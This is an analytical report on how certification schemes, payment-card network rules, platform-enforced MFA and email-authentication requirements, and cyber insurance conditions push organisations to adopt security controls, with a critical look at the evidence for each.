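The UK government published Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* in October 2024. Much of its evidence consists of certified organisations' opinions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified*, 82% of the users surveyed were confident that the controls protect against common threats, and 80% believed that they reduce risk. People who have paid for a certificate are likely to think well of it, so these answers are weak evidence that certification prevents attacks.

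On the day the evaluation came out, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, announced that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim on their insurance than uncertified ones. She said in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that "we can now prove" the scheme works.

The figure doesn't prove that, because organisations choose whether to certify, and careful ones are probably likelier to apply.

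The table shows how much of the observed 92% gap this could explain. It assumes that careless firms make 6 claims a year per 100 firms, and that all certified firms and a fifth of uncertified ones are careful. For different rates at which careful firms would claim without the certificate, it shows how much the certificate itself must have reduced claims to produce the gap.

| Claims per 100 careful firms without a certificate (invented) | Average per 100 uncertified firms | Claims per 100 certified firms | Reduction due to the certificate |
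|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (same as careless firms) | 6.0 | 0.48 | 92% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 0.42 | 79% |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.39 | 4.9 | 0.39 | 0% |

The certificate would have no effect only if careless firms made claims about 15 times as often as careful ones. General carefulness alone seems unlikely to explain a gap that wide, so the certificate, or the work firms do to get it, probably prevents some attacks. But if careless firms make claims three times as often, which is easy to believe, the true reduction falls to 79%.

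Other things could inflate the figure. Many certification bodies include insurance with the certificate, often free. A small firm that never went looking for cover may forget that it has any, and an attack it doesn't report leaves no claim. Before the 92% figure, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had given a reduction of 80%, based on organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024). Using the same policy is a good control for the terms of the cover, though it doesn't deal with carefulness. (CyberSmart sells help with certification.)

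The jump from 80% to 92% is a reason for caution. It means that certified firms' claim rate fell from 20% to 8% of the other firms' rate in about a year, while the scheme still rested on the same five controls. Either there are so few claims that the ratio can swing a lot, or the two comparisons used different groups.

Clark also mentioned that organisations that require Cyber Essentials from their suppliers have fewer incidents involving those suppliers. That could be better evidence, because these suppliers certified to meet a buyer's requirement and didn't volunteer. But the buyers chose to impose the requirement, and they may also vet their suppliers more closely in other ways. The most reliable test would be to offer free certification to a random half of a group of small firms and compare incidents in the two halves, including incidents at firms that declined the offer.

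### Reach, depth and speed

| | FedRAMP | Cyber Essentials |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Cloud services that federal agencies use | Suppliers on certain UK government contracts |
| Certified | About 660 services in July 2026 | About 31,000 organisations in February 2024 |
| Who checks | An independent assessor, an agency and FedRAMP | A certification body reviews answers; Plus adds testing |
| Typical cost of entry | $300,000 to $3.7 million | A few hundred pounds at the basic level |
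| How a new rule reaches holders | On one date for all | At each holder's next yearly renewal |

Cyber Essentials has nearly 50 times as many certificate holders as FedRAMP, but each certificate mostly protects the firm that holds it. A single FedRAMP-certified cloud service can hold data for dozens of agencies and serve thousands of private customers. If the provider runs one version for all of them, any flaw it fixes to keep its certificate is fixed for everyone. Some providers run a separate edition for government, in which case their private customers may not benefit.

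FedRAMP's requirements go much deeper than those of Cyber Essentials, though the Microsoft case shows how far practice can fall short of them. The basic Cyber Essentials certificate relies on the organisation's own answers, so there is a higher risk that firms comply only on paper. It also covers neither central logging nor EDR, but its five controls address the ways most small firms actually get attacked.

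FedRAMP and Cyber Essentials are closer than their reputations suggest in how quickly they apply new requirements to suppliers that are already certified. A requirement added to the Cyber Essentials questionnaire reaches each holder at its next renewal, so if renewals are spread evenly it takes six months on average and a year at most, plus any lead time. Under FedRAMP's NTC-0014, providers had just under six months until the mandatory date and nearly nine until the end of the grace period. The schemes differ more in how long they take to certify a new firm. A well-run small business can get the basic Cyber Essentials certificate in days or weeks, whereas FedRAMP's old route often took more than a year.

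### Small suppliers

A common complaint about such conditions is that large companies can absorb the cost and small ones can't. This is plainly justified for FedRAMP, at least for the old route, because a fixed cost near $1 million is trivial for Microsoft and out of reach for a ten-person software firm. A rule meant to improve security therefore also reduces competition. It is hard to say whether the burden is shrinking. FedRAMP proposed collecting data on assessment costs in January 2026 and dropped the idea a month later after public comments, according to its public notices.

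Companies have also objected that they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, replied that companies that can't do this shouldn't be allowed to sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). He is right about services that hold tax or medical records, since attackers don't care how small the supplier is, but his argument is less convincing for a tool that schedules meeting rooms. Class A and the end of the sponsor requirement answer the objection better because they lower the cost of entry without lowering the standard for sensitive data. A small firm can also build on a cloud platform that is already certified and inherit many of its controls.

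In Britain the fee is a minor obstacle, and the work needed to pass is a bigger one. A firm whose computers no longer receive updates has to replace or disconnect them before it can be certified. In the impact evaluation, 69% of those surveyed said certification had made them more competitive, but the survey is unlikely to have included firms that gave up bidding because they couldn't pass.

Another response is to check a supplier's security after awarding the contract. In July 2026 the VA told its buyers that a cloud company can bid for and win a contract without an existing FedRAMP certificate, but must supply its security documents after the award (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). This spares small firms from spending heavily on a certificate before they have a customer. It also weakens the VA's position, because by the time the documents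 arrive, it has already picked the supplier and staff are waiting for the system.

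## Rules imposed by contract: payment card security and the shift of fraud losses

When a shop stores card numbers carelessly, it mostly puts other people's money at risk, because the banks that issued the cards usually refund customers for fraud. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks therefore set security rules for everyone who handles card data. They can do this without a statute because a shop that wants to take cards has to accept their terms.

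### How a network reaches a shop

When a customer pays by card, the shop sends the transaction to its bank, the acquirer. The card network passes it to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The network has contracts with the banks but usually none with the shop. It holds the acquirer responsible for the shop's security, and the acquirer puts the same responsibility on the shop in their contract.

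The rules are in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which dates from 2004. A council founded by five card networks maintains it. The standard's 12 main requirements cover measures such as firewalls, encryption, access control, logging and regular security tests.

A merchant's size determines how it has to prove compliance. The networks' levels differ slightly, but Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, give a version that roughly fits most of them:

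| Level | Card transactions a year | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 6 million | Questionnaire, quarterly scans and an on-site audit |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Questionnaire and quarterly scans; sometimes an audit |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million | Questionnaire and quarterly scans |
| 4 | Under 20,000 | Questionnaire and quarterly scans |

The merchant fills in the questionnaire itself. It hires a company to run the scans, which test the merchant's internet-facing servers remotely and automatically. An on-site auditor can also inspect databases and patches and interview staff, but most merchants are too small to need an audit.

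If a merchant doesn't meet the security requirements, the card network fines the acquirer, which can usually recover the money from the merchant. A breach of card data could bring fines of up to $500,000 per incident, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, 2007). The networks can also stop a merchant from taking cards.

A breached company can pay far more for card issuers' losses than it pays in fines. Issuers have to replace stolen cards and absorb the fraud losses, and the card networks help them recover some of that money. Heartland Payment Systems, which processes card payments for merchants, agreed to pay Visa's issuers up to $60 million over a 2008 breach, according to Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement*.

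### Visa's payments and fines

Two years after the standard came out, only 36% of Visa's Level 1 merchants in the US and 15% of those at Level 2 complied, according to ATM Marketplace's *Visa announces PCI-compliance rewards for retailers* (2006). Visa had already fined acquirers $3.4 million in 2005 and $4.6 million in 2006. In December 2006 it announced a stronger programme, aimed at the banks of its 1,200 largest merchants. These merchants accounted for about two-thirds of its transaction volume, according to Computerwoche's *Visa USA adds financial component to security program*. The programme had three main parts:

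- Visa set aside $20 million to reward acquirers whose merchants complied by 31 August 2007.
- It would fine acquirers $25,000 a month for each Level 1 merchant that missed a deadline of 30 September, and $5,000 a month for each Level 2 merchant that missed one of 31 December.
- From 1 October, acquirers could get Visa's lower interchange rates only on sales by compliant merchants, as insideARM reported. Interchange is the fee an acquirer pays the issuer on each sale.

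The interchange rule could cost a merchant as much as the fines. Suppose a merchant just inside Level 1 makes 6 million sales a year averaging $50, or $300 million. Losing a discount of 0.1 percentage points would cost it $300,000 a year, the same as twelve monthly fines. A merchant ten times the size would lose $3 million a year but face the same fines.

| Share of merchants in compliance | Level 1 | Level 2 |
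|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | 36% | 15% |
| July 2007 | about 40% | |
| October 2007 | 65% | 43% |
| End of 2007 | 77% | 62% |

*Visa: Large Retailer PCI Compliance Hits 65 Percent* (Schuman, 2007) gives the October figure for Level 1, and its growth rates imply the July figure. *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing* (Schuman, 2008) gives the figures for the end of the year.

Compliance at Level 1 rose by only about four points in the first seven months, then by 25 points in the next three. Merchants must have started much of the work earlier, but they finished it around the time of the financial deadlines. The deadlines for the reward, the fines and the interchange rule fell within about a month of each other, so we cannot tell which mattered most.

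The programme probably caused a good part of the rise in compliance. The largest merchants had taken two years to reach 36%, then gained 41 points in a single year. However, Visa published no comparison group, and other retailers must also have been frightened into action when the retailer TJX disclosed an enormous theft of card data in January 2007.

Visa also softened some penalties as the deadline approached and many retailers were still not certified, according to eWeek's *Visa Relaxes Retail Credit Card Security Threats*. A card network earns money from transactions, so it can hardly cut off a third of its biggest merchants. The US government had the same difficulty with Microsoft's cloud.

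### Passing once and staying compliant

An annual assessment gives companies a reason to bring their security controls up to standard once a year. Verizon, which assesses companies against PCI DSS, measures how many stay compliant between assessments. It checks them some months before the annual assessment and counts a company as fully compliant only if every applicable control is in place. Nearly all of these companies had passed an earlier assessment.

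| Year | Fully compliant at the interim check | Average share of controls missing, all companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 11.1% | 14.4% |
| 2013 | 20.0% | 6.4% |
| 2014 | 37.1% | 7.4% |
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

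The figures up to 2016 come from Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) and the later ones from its *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024). The dates of the early figures are somewhat uncertain. SecurityWeek, reporting on an earlier edition, dated the 11.1% to 2013 and the 20% to 2014. According to Inside Privacy, a still older Verizon report found 22%, so the series probably starts from an unusually low point.

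The last column shows that the average company was missing fewer controls in 2023 than in 2016, even though far more companies fell short of full compliance. Among those that fell short, the average share of controls missing dropped from 13% to about 5% (4.5% divided by the 85.7% of companies that fell short). A company missing a single control does not count as fully compliant, much as one system could keep a federal agency at logging tier 0.

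The 2023 sample was also small. Verizon's percentages for that year are consistent with nine fully compliant companies out of 63. If those 63 were a random sample, the true share could be between about 8% and 25%, still well below the 2016 figure. Verizon attributes part of the decline to the pandemic, which reduced the number of assessments in 2021 and 2022. It attributes part of the 2023 drop to the work of moving to a new version of the standard.

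Companies did worst on regular security testing, where only 47.6% had everything in place in 2023. This testing is easy to neglect between assessments because companies must repeat scans and tests all year.

PCI DSS 4.0 came out in 2022 with 64 new requirements and was the largest change since 2004, according to Verizon (2023). It replaced the previous version in the spring of 2024, and companies had until 31 March 2025 to meet the new requirements that did not apply immediately. Since then, nearly everyone who logs in to systems that hold card data has needed MFA, which the previous version required mainly for administrators and remote users. Online shops also have to list and authorise the scripts on their payment pages, because attackers plant code there that copies card numbers as customers type them.

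The final deadline came three years after publication, a long lead time for a defence as familiar as MFA. Verizon's series ends before that deadline, so it doesn't show how many companies met it.

### Breaches at companies that had passed

Heartland passed its assessment on 30 April 2008. Two weeks later attackers began capturing card data from its systems, its chief executive said in SC Magazine's *Change of heart*. Visa and Mastercard replied that something had changed in those two weeks and put Heartland out of compliance. Computerworld reported that Visa later removed Heartland and RBS WorldPay, another breached processor, from its list of compliant companies. Heartland lost half its market value and spent more than $32 million on legal fees, investigations and reserves, according to Bank Systems & Technology. The retailer Target had also passed its assessment before thieves took the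 details of 40 million cards in 2013.

Ellen Richey, Visa's chief risk officer, said after the Heartland breach that "no compromised entity" had yet been found compliant at the time of a breach. Verizon later reported the same for nearly 300 card breaches it investigated between 2010 and 2016.

None of the 300 breached companies was fully compliant, which is stronger evidence that compliance reduces risk than critics tend to allow. From 2012 to 2016, an average of about a third of the companies Verizon assessed were fully compliant at the interim check. If compliance made no difference to the risk, and the breached companies were otherwise similar, about 100 of the 300 should have been compliant, and chance can't explain a gap that large.

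But investigators examine breached companies differently from the way assessors examine others. An assessor has a week or two to look for problems anywhere in a company, whereas an investigator already knows that attackers got in and can look for how. The 12 requirements are so broad that almost any way in, such as an unpatched server, a weak password or a badly configured firewall, violates at least one of them.

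Vijayan (2015) notes that the council's argument sounds circular: compliant companies cannot be breached, so a breached company cannot have been compliant. By that reasoning, no breach could count as evidence against the standard.

Troy Leach, the council's chief technology officer, made a more modest claim in *Council CTO on Verizon's Payment Security Report*, an interview by Goodspeed (2017). He said that an assessment confirms a company's defences at one moment, and that some breaches start in systems nobody assessed, such as a forgotten wireless network. That is fair, but it also means a bank can learn little from a certificate about a merchant's security six months later.

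Results for a single requirement are more informative. About 80% of the breached companies fell short on protecting stored card data, compared with 23% of the companies Verizon assessed in 2016. The investigators' hindsight probably accounts for some of the gap. A proper test would require the same examiners to inspect breached and unbreached companies without knowing which were which.

### A flawed shop that passed

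In 2019, Rahaman and colleagues tested the scans by building an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A remote scan could detect 29 of them, and the rules require a shop to fix 26 of those to get a certificate. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of them on the council's approved list. They fixed only what each company told them to fix and had the shop scanned again.

| Scanner | Approved | Price | Flaws found at first, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
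|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified the shop while it was sending sensitive information unencrypted. None found the planted SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker enter database commands through a login form. Scanners 1 and 4 ran on the same system, so a merchant could pay six times as much for the same result.

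Merchants choose and pay their scanning companies, so a company that demands more repairs is less attractive to them. Shops with no on-site audit can therefore end up compliant only on paper, even if nobody lies.

The researchers then ran their own, gentler scan on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have kept them from being certified. Some of these sites may never have gone through an official scan, so the figure is not a failure rate for certificates. It also doesn't measure how many of these flaws attackers used.

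### Moving the losses instead of setting a deadline

The networks took a different approach to counterfeit cards in the US. The data on a magnetic stripe stays the same, so a thief who copies it can make a working card. A chip generates a new code for each payment, which makes a copy nearly useless, but only if the shop's terminal reads chips.

Issuers used to bear most losses from counterfeit cards in US shops. On 1 October 2015 the card networks moved those losses to whichever side, issuer or merchant, had not adopted chips, as Visa's *EMV Liability Shift* explains. The change did not require anyone to buy a new terminal by a set date, but if a thief copied the magnetic stripe of a chip card and used the copy at a stripe-only terminal, the shop now generally paid.

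Nobody had to certify a chip terminal for an auditor, because the record of each payment shows whether the terminal read a chip. That record makes losses from fraud at the terminal easy to assign. Losses from stolen card data are much harder to assign, because thieves may use the data months later in hundreds of other shops.

| Date | US merchant locations taking chip cards | Share of storefronts | Fall in counterfeit fraud at upgraded merchants | Fall at all merchants |
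|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 392,000 | roughly 8% | | |
| October 2016 | 1.7 million | 37% | | |
| December 2017 | 2.7 million | 59% | 70% | |
| December 2018 | 3.1 million | 68% | 80% | 48% |
| June 2019 | 3.7 million | 80% | 87% | 62% |

These figures come from updates by Visa (2016, 2017, 2018, 2019), except the first percentage, which follows from the later ones. Each fall in fraud is measured from late 2015 to a month shortly before the relevant update.

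Visa announced its plan for US chip cards about four years before the shift in fraud losses, according to its *One Year Anniversary of U.S. Chip Card Launch Marks Significant Progress* (2016). Still, only about one storefront in twelve accepted chip cards just before the shift. More than half did within about two years, but reaching 80% took nearly two years more.

The incentive varied greatly from shop to shop. If a terminal costs $600, an electronics shop that would otherwise lose $5,000 a year to counterfeit cards recovers the cost in under two months. A café that would lose $100 a year needs six years, so it may sensibly wait until its old terminal breaks.

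In early 2016, many merchants had bought chip terminals but couldn't switch them on because the banks had to certify them first and had a long backlog. Merchants sued the card networks, saying that their fraud bills had soared while they waited. In July 2016, Visa temporarily stopped banks from charging merchants for counterfeit frauds of less than $25.

Counterfeit fraud fell by 87% at merchants that had upgraded by 2019 but by only 62% overall, and some of it may have moved to shops that still relied on the magnetic stripe. Suppose total counterfeit fraud in 2015 was 100 units and the upgraded merchants accounted for 80. An 87% fall would leave them with 10.4 units. The total fell to 38, so the other shops would have had 27.6 units, up 38% from 20. If the upgraded merchants' original share was below about 71%, fraud fell at the other shops too, but by much less.

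Criminals also moved online, where the buyer types in the card number and the chip is not used. Visa's counterfeit figures leave out online fraud, so they overstate the fall in total card fraud. The liability shift gave online shops no new reason to act, since they already bore most of their fraud losses and had no terminals to replace.

The networks originally planned to shift liability for counterfeit fraud at petrol pumps in October 2017, but postponed the change to October 2020 and then to April 2021, five and a half years after the shift for shops. Fitting a chip reader can mean replacing the pump's payment electronics or the whole pump, and sometimes digging up concrete to lay new cables. Equipment and qualified technicians were also scarce. Criminals could still easily use counterfeit cards at stripe-only pumps during the delay. Issuers continued to cover those losses, so a station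 owner who had paid for chip readers in 2016 gained little from them until 2021.

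## Requirements that platforms enforce in their own software

A company that runs a login page or a mail service can check for a security measure every time somebody uses the service, and refuse anyone who lacks it. Nobody then has to audit that measure separately. A softer version of the check shows a warning but lets the user continue. A card network can't see inside a shop's computers, so it relies on questionnaires, scans and auditors.

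| Platform rule | Announced | Enforcement began | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: MFA for people who contribute code | May 2022 | March 2023 | 16.5% of active users | Nearly 95% of those told to enrol, by April 2024 |
| Microsoft: MFA for managing Azure | August 2024 | October 2024 | | Portal rule applied to all customers by March 2025 |
| Google and Yahoo: authentication of bulk email | October 2023 | February 2024 | | 65% less unauthenticated mail to Gmail users |
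| Chrome: warnings on sites without HTTPS | September 2016 | January 2017 | 30–45% of page loads (2015) | 95–99% of page loads (about 2020) |

### Logins at GitHub and Azure

GitHub hosts much of the world's software code, so an attacker who takes over a developer's account can plant malicious code in programs that many people install. In May 2022 only about 16.5% of GitHub's active users had multi-factor authentication (MFA), according to its *Software security starts with the developer* (2022). The company announced that everyone who contributes code would need MFA by the end of 2023. By April 2024 nearly 95% of the contributors it had told to enrol had done so, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024).

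That 95% covers only the accounts GitHub selected. In April 2025, 16 months after the original deadline, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, reported that almost 50% of contributing users had MFA. GitHub's count of contributors includes people who only comment on projects, so the share among people who write code is probably higher. GitHub still selects accounts by what their owners have done on the site, according to its *About mandatory two-factor authentication*, and many users have never faced the requirement.

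The rule almost certainly caused most of the enrolment among the selected users. MFA had been available on GitHub for years, and five in six users had not enabled it. GitHub enrolled users in groups, so it could have measured the effect more exactly by comparing enrolled groups with those still waiting, but its 2024 results give only totals. Mike Hanley, then its security chief, said in IT Brew's *GitHub convinced 95% of code contributors to opt into 2FA* (2024) that it was too early to claim any fall in breaches.

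A stolen administrator password could expose the servers and databases that customers run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft began requiring multifactor authentication for Azure's web portal in October 2024 and had extended this to all customer organisations by March 2025, according to its *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication*. A second phase, from 1 October 2025, covers command-line tools and other programs that create, change or delete resources.

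The 100% figure is hard to reconcile with the extensions Microsoft offered. Customers with complex systems could postpone the first phase until 30 September 2025 and the second until 1 July 2026, yet Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) already described MFA as mandatory for all Azure users. Microsoft also doesn't enforce the rule in its separate cloud for the US government, which ordered its agencies to adopt MFA in 2021.

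Once the rule applies to a customer, an administrator without MFA can't change anything, so compliance is nearly complete by design. It is much less clear how many administrators already had MFA. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports phishing-resistant MFA on 99.97% of user and device pairs at Microsoft, but gives no figure for customers.

### Email and web traffic

Mail servers can reliably spot a forged sender only if the domain's real owner has published authentication records, and many owners have not. One such record, SPF, lists the servers allowed to send a domain's mail. Earlier studies reviewed in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records on 37% to 54% of the million most popular web domains.

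In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to authenticate their mail. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* set the threshold at 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. An earlier Google authentication rule had already cut the unauthenticated mail that Gmail users received by 75%.

Domain owners responded quickly. In the first sixty days of 2024, 2.5 million domains published new authentication records, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail also reports Google's results from that October: 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, 265 billion fewer messages in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders following good practice. If the first two figures cover the same period, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. Some of the fall may come from senders who gave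 up rather than authenticate their mail. Spammers can also authenticate mail from domains they own.

Google's rule applies much more widely than the 2017 federal directive on email, which bound only US agencies, because bulk senders everywhere need Gmail to accept their mail.

Browser makers put pressure on website owners by warning visitors about pages that don't use HTTPS. Chrome began marking login and payment pages without HTTPS as "not secure" in January 2017, and all other pages without it in July 2018. HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, according to Google.

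The warnings account for only part of the growth in HTTPS use, which was already under way before they appeared. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, had been giving away the necessary certificates since late 2015. The measure also counts page loads instead of websites. If ten large sites receive 80% of page loads, converting those ten raises the figure by 80 percentage points, even if no other site switches.

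HTTPS adoption has largely stalled since 2020, so Google decided to make Chrome ask users for permission before opening any public site without HTTPS. Users have been able to turn this setting on since 2022. Google planned to turn it on by default in April 2026 for people who had chosen extra protection and in October 2026 for everyone else, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*. In a trial on a small share of users, the warning appeared on fewer than 3% of page loads, according to Cloudwards' *Google Chrome Will Make HTTPS Default in October 2026*.

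### How a staged rollout limits the damage

A platform that refuses service can do a lot of harm by mistake. If it locks out a developer who was about to fix a dangerous flaw, everyone who uses the software stays exposed. GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022) sets out a procedure for avoiding this:

1. GitHub enrolled users in groups, with priority for accounts that could do the most harm if stolen. After each group it checked how many users had succeeded, how many had locked themselves out and how many had asked for help, and used the results to set the size and date of the next group.
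2. Each user got about 45 days' notice by email and by banners on the site.
3. After the deadline, users could put off the prompt for up to a week. The week started only when they next signed in, so nobody came back from holiday to a locked account.
4. Twenty-eight days after setup, GitHub asked users to prove that their second factor worked. Anyone already signed in could repair a faulty setup on the spot. GitHub credits this check with helping 25% of users fix their settings.
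5. Users who had lost their second factor could apply to recover the account by confirming their email address and offering further proof, such as a device that was already signed in. Support staff reviewed each request and replied within three working days, according to GitHub. The review matters because an attacker can also claim to have lost a phone.

Enrolling users in groups also keeps down the cost of support. If a platform enrols a million users at once and 2% of them lock themselves out, it receives 20,000 requests for help within a few weeks. With ten groups of 100,000, it receives 2,000 from the first group. If it then fixes a confusing screen and halves the error rate, it receives 1,000 from each of the other nine, for a total of 11,000 spread over many months.

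GitHub expected to need more support staff, Hanley told IT Brew. Instead, support requests about MFA fell by a third, and account recoveries that took significant staff time fell by 54%. This was presumably because GitHub had spent much of the previous year improving its setup and recovery screens.

Google phased in its email rule by message instead of by user. In February 2024 it began returning temporary errors on a small percentage of non-compliant mail, with codes to help senders find the fault, according to a statement quoted in ALTA's *Google Cracking Down Against Spammers to Protect Gmail Users* (2024). In April 2024 it began rejecting some of that mail. It stepped up enforcement in November 2025, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. The gradual start helped people who had missed the announcement. In a survey by Mailgun, an email delivery company, 37% of senders didn't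 know about the new rules, though most bulk senders did.

Microsoft let Azure customers run the new rule in a test mode first, to see what it would block. But Microsoft's notice was vaguer than GitHub's. Practical 365 complained that Microsoft would apply the second phase "gradually", so customers couldn't tell which day it would reach them.

David Bradbury, security chief of Okta, which runs logins for other companies, found that the last 5–10% of coverage almost always took more resources than the first 90–95%. Bradbury (2025), in *Okta's Secure by Design Pledge*, attributes this to exceptions and unusual setups that each need their own engineering.

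### Programs that log in without a person

MFA requires a person to supply the second factor. On npm, the registry of JavaScript packages that GitHub also runs, many developers have a build system publish new versions automatically. The system logs in with a token, a long secret string that works like a password. By the end of 2022 GitHub required MFA for the maintainers of npm's most widely used packages, but an attacker could still bypass it with a stolen token.

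In September 2025 a self-replicating worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm by taking over maintainers' accounts and stealing tokens and other secrets. GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages, according to its post *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. Two months earlier npm had introduced trusted publishing, which lets a build system publish packages without storing a token. GitHub had planned to let developers adopt it in their own time, but after the worm it decided it couldn't wait for them to do so.

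GitHub is taking well over a year to close the gap that lets npm tokens publish packages without multi-factor authentication (MFA). In December 2025 it cancelled npm's classic tokens but let developers create new ones that skipped MFA, and those that could publish lasted at most 90 days, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). On 19 May 2026, after a related attack, npm cancelled every token that could both publish and skip MFA, which broke some automated publishing, according to VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. Tokens that skip MFA have been unable to change account settings since July 2026, and GitHub plans to stop them from publishing directly around January 2027, according to its *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026).

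The May reset took effect far faster than any staged rollout could have, but it broke publishing. A platform can reasonably accept that disruption during an attack, because each week of notice to honest users also gives the attackers another week.

GitHub also changed how npm installs packages. The worm hid in scripts that ran automatically during installation. Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, runs such scripts only if the user allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Users who upgrade get this protection even if they don't know about the problem.

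### What platforms can't check, and what they perhaps shouldn't decide

Platform enforcement works only where one company controls access and its software can detect the security measure. GitHub can detect whether a login used a second factor, but not whether a hospital keeps offline backups or reads its security logs. The payment card standard, PCI DSS, covers log review, but a person has to check that the review happens.

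A platform's requirements also do not cover systems outside it, and they may not cover everything that runs on it. Microsoft's rule applies to people who manage Azure, but each customer decides how users log in to the applications it runs there. A company can therefore comply fully and still have a payroll system on Azure that requires only a password.

A more political objection is that these rules give private firms the power of a regulator. Google can impose work on millions of website owners and email senders who never agreed to it and can't vote Google out. They can't easily leave either, because the rules only work on people who need the platform. A firm could also choose requirements that suit its own products.

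Defenders of these requirements can reply that accepting a password alone is also a decision by the platform, and that other users bear the consequences. Those users may well want the stricter rule. *What Johnny thinks about using two-factor authentication on GitHub* (2024) surveyed 110 open-source developers, who rated MFA for a project's owner among the most important protections. Platforms also have a reason to be careful, because they lose business when they shut out honest customers. GitHub kept text-message codes, the weakest method, for people who can't use anything better.

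These replies are fairly convincing for MFA, which is cheap and protects other people. They would be weaker for a requirement that was expensive or that only the platform's own product could meet. Platforms can address much of the objection by giving long notice, allowing appeals and letting customers choose their supplier. Azure allows that choice by accepting MFA from other companies.

### Asking a few platforms to change their defaults

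A government that wants millions of organisations to adopt a defence could try persuading a few dozen platforms instead. CISA did this in May 2024 with its Secure by Design pledge. Signatories promise to work towards seven goals within a year, including wider use of MFA, fewer default passwords and faster patching by customers. Nearly 70 companies signed initially, and CISA listed 367 by June 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* pointed out that CISA can do little if a company picks only the goals it likes.

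The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* describes changes that signatories reported six months into the pledge. Amazon's cloud business had started to require MFA for administrator accounts, and since April 2024 nearly 700,000 of its customers had enrolled for the first time. Okta said 91% of its customers' administrators used MFA, and by May 2025 it required MFA for all access to its administration consoles. Fortinet, which makes firewalls, had turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and said that customers were patching more. Fortinet gave no figure and Amazon gave a count without a total, so neither report shows what share of customers is now protected.

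Much of this would have happened without the pledge. Amazon's security chief said the company was already "well aligned" with it on the day it signed, and the security company Sophos had already made MFA compulsory. Microsoft had launched its own security programme six months before the pledge. The best evidence that the pledge helped comes from Bradbury, who wrote that having to demonstrate progress pushed Okta to improve even where its controls were mature. The pledge probably brought some changes forward at companies that were already willing to make them. Jon Clay of the security company Trend Micro noted that the signatories were a very small fraction of the world's developers.

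Okta's report also suggests that the threat of losing support moved customers far more than reassurance did. In July 2024 Okta released a safer version of a program that customers run on their own servers, and 44% had installed it within 90 days. Okta then told the rest that it might stop supporting older versions, and adoption reached 83%. A separate campaign, which only reassured customers that automatic updates were safe, raised their use by 6%. The comparison is rough, because some customers would have upgraded later anyway and many had good reasons to distrust automatic updates on servers.

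A government would therefore do better to ask platforms for a date when they will start refusing insecure logins than for general progress on MFA. It should also ask them to publish the share of active accounts that can't be opened with a password alone. A law could impose this on unwilling companies but would take longer. It should specify the result rather than the method, because methods become outdated. GitHub, for example, already plans to replace the phone-app codes that npm users rely on with methods that resist phishing. The US government could start without a law by writing the requirement into its own contract for the Azure cloud where Microsoft doesn't yet enforce MFA.

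## Insurance conditions: how insurers came to require MFA, and what it changed

An insurer can't check every login to a customer's systems, as GitHub can on its own site, so it mostly has to ask the customer about them. A cyber insurance policy pays part of the cost of an attack, such as lost income, investigators, lawyers and sometimes a ransom. It typically lasts a year, and at each renewal the insurer can ask new questions, raise the price or decline to continue. Insurers did little with this power until ransomware losses jumped around 2020. By August 2022 most required MFA, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

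### Pressure before, during and after the policy year

An applicant answers questions about its defences, usually through a broker, who finds insurers for clients and earns a commission. The insurer can then refuse cover, charge more, cap what it will pay, or set a higher deductible, the part of a loss the customer pays first.

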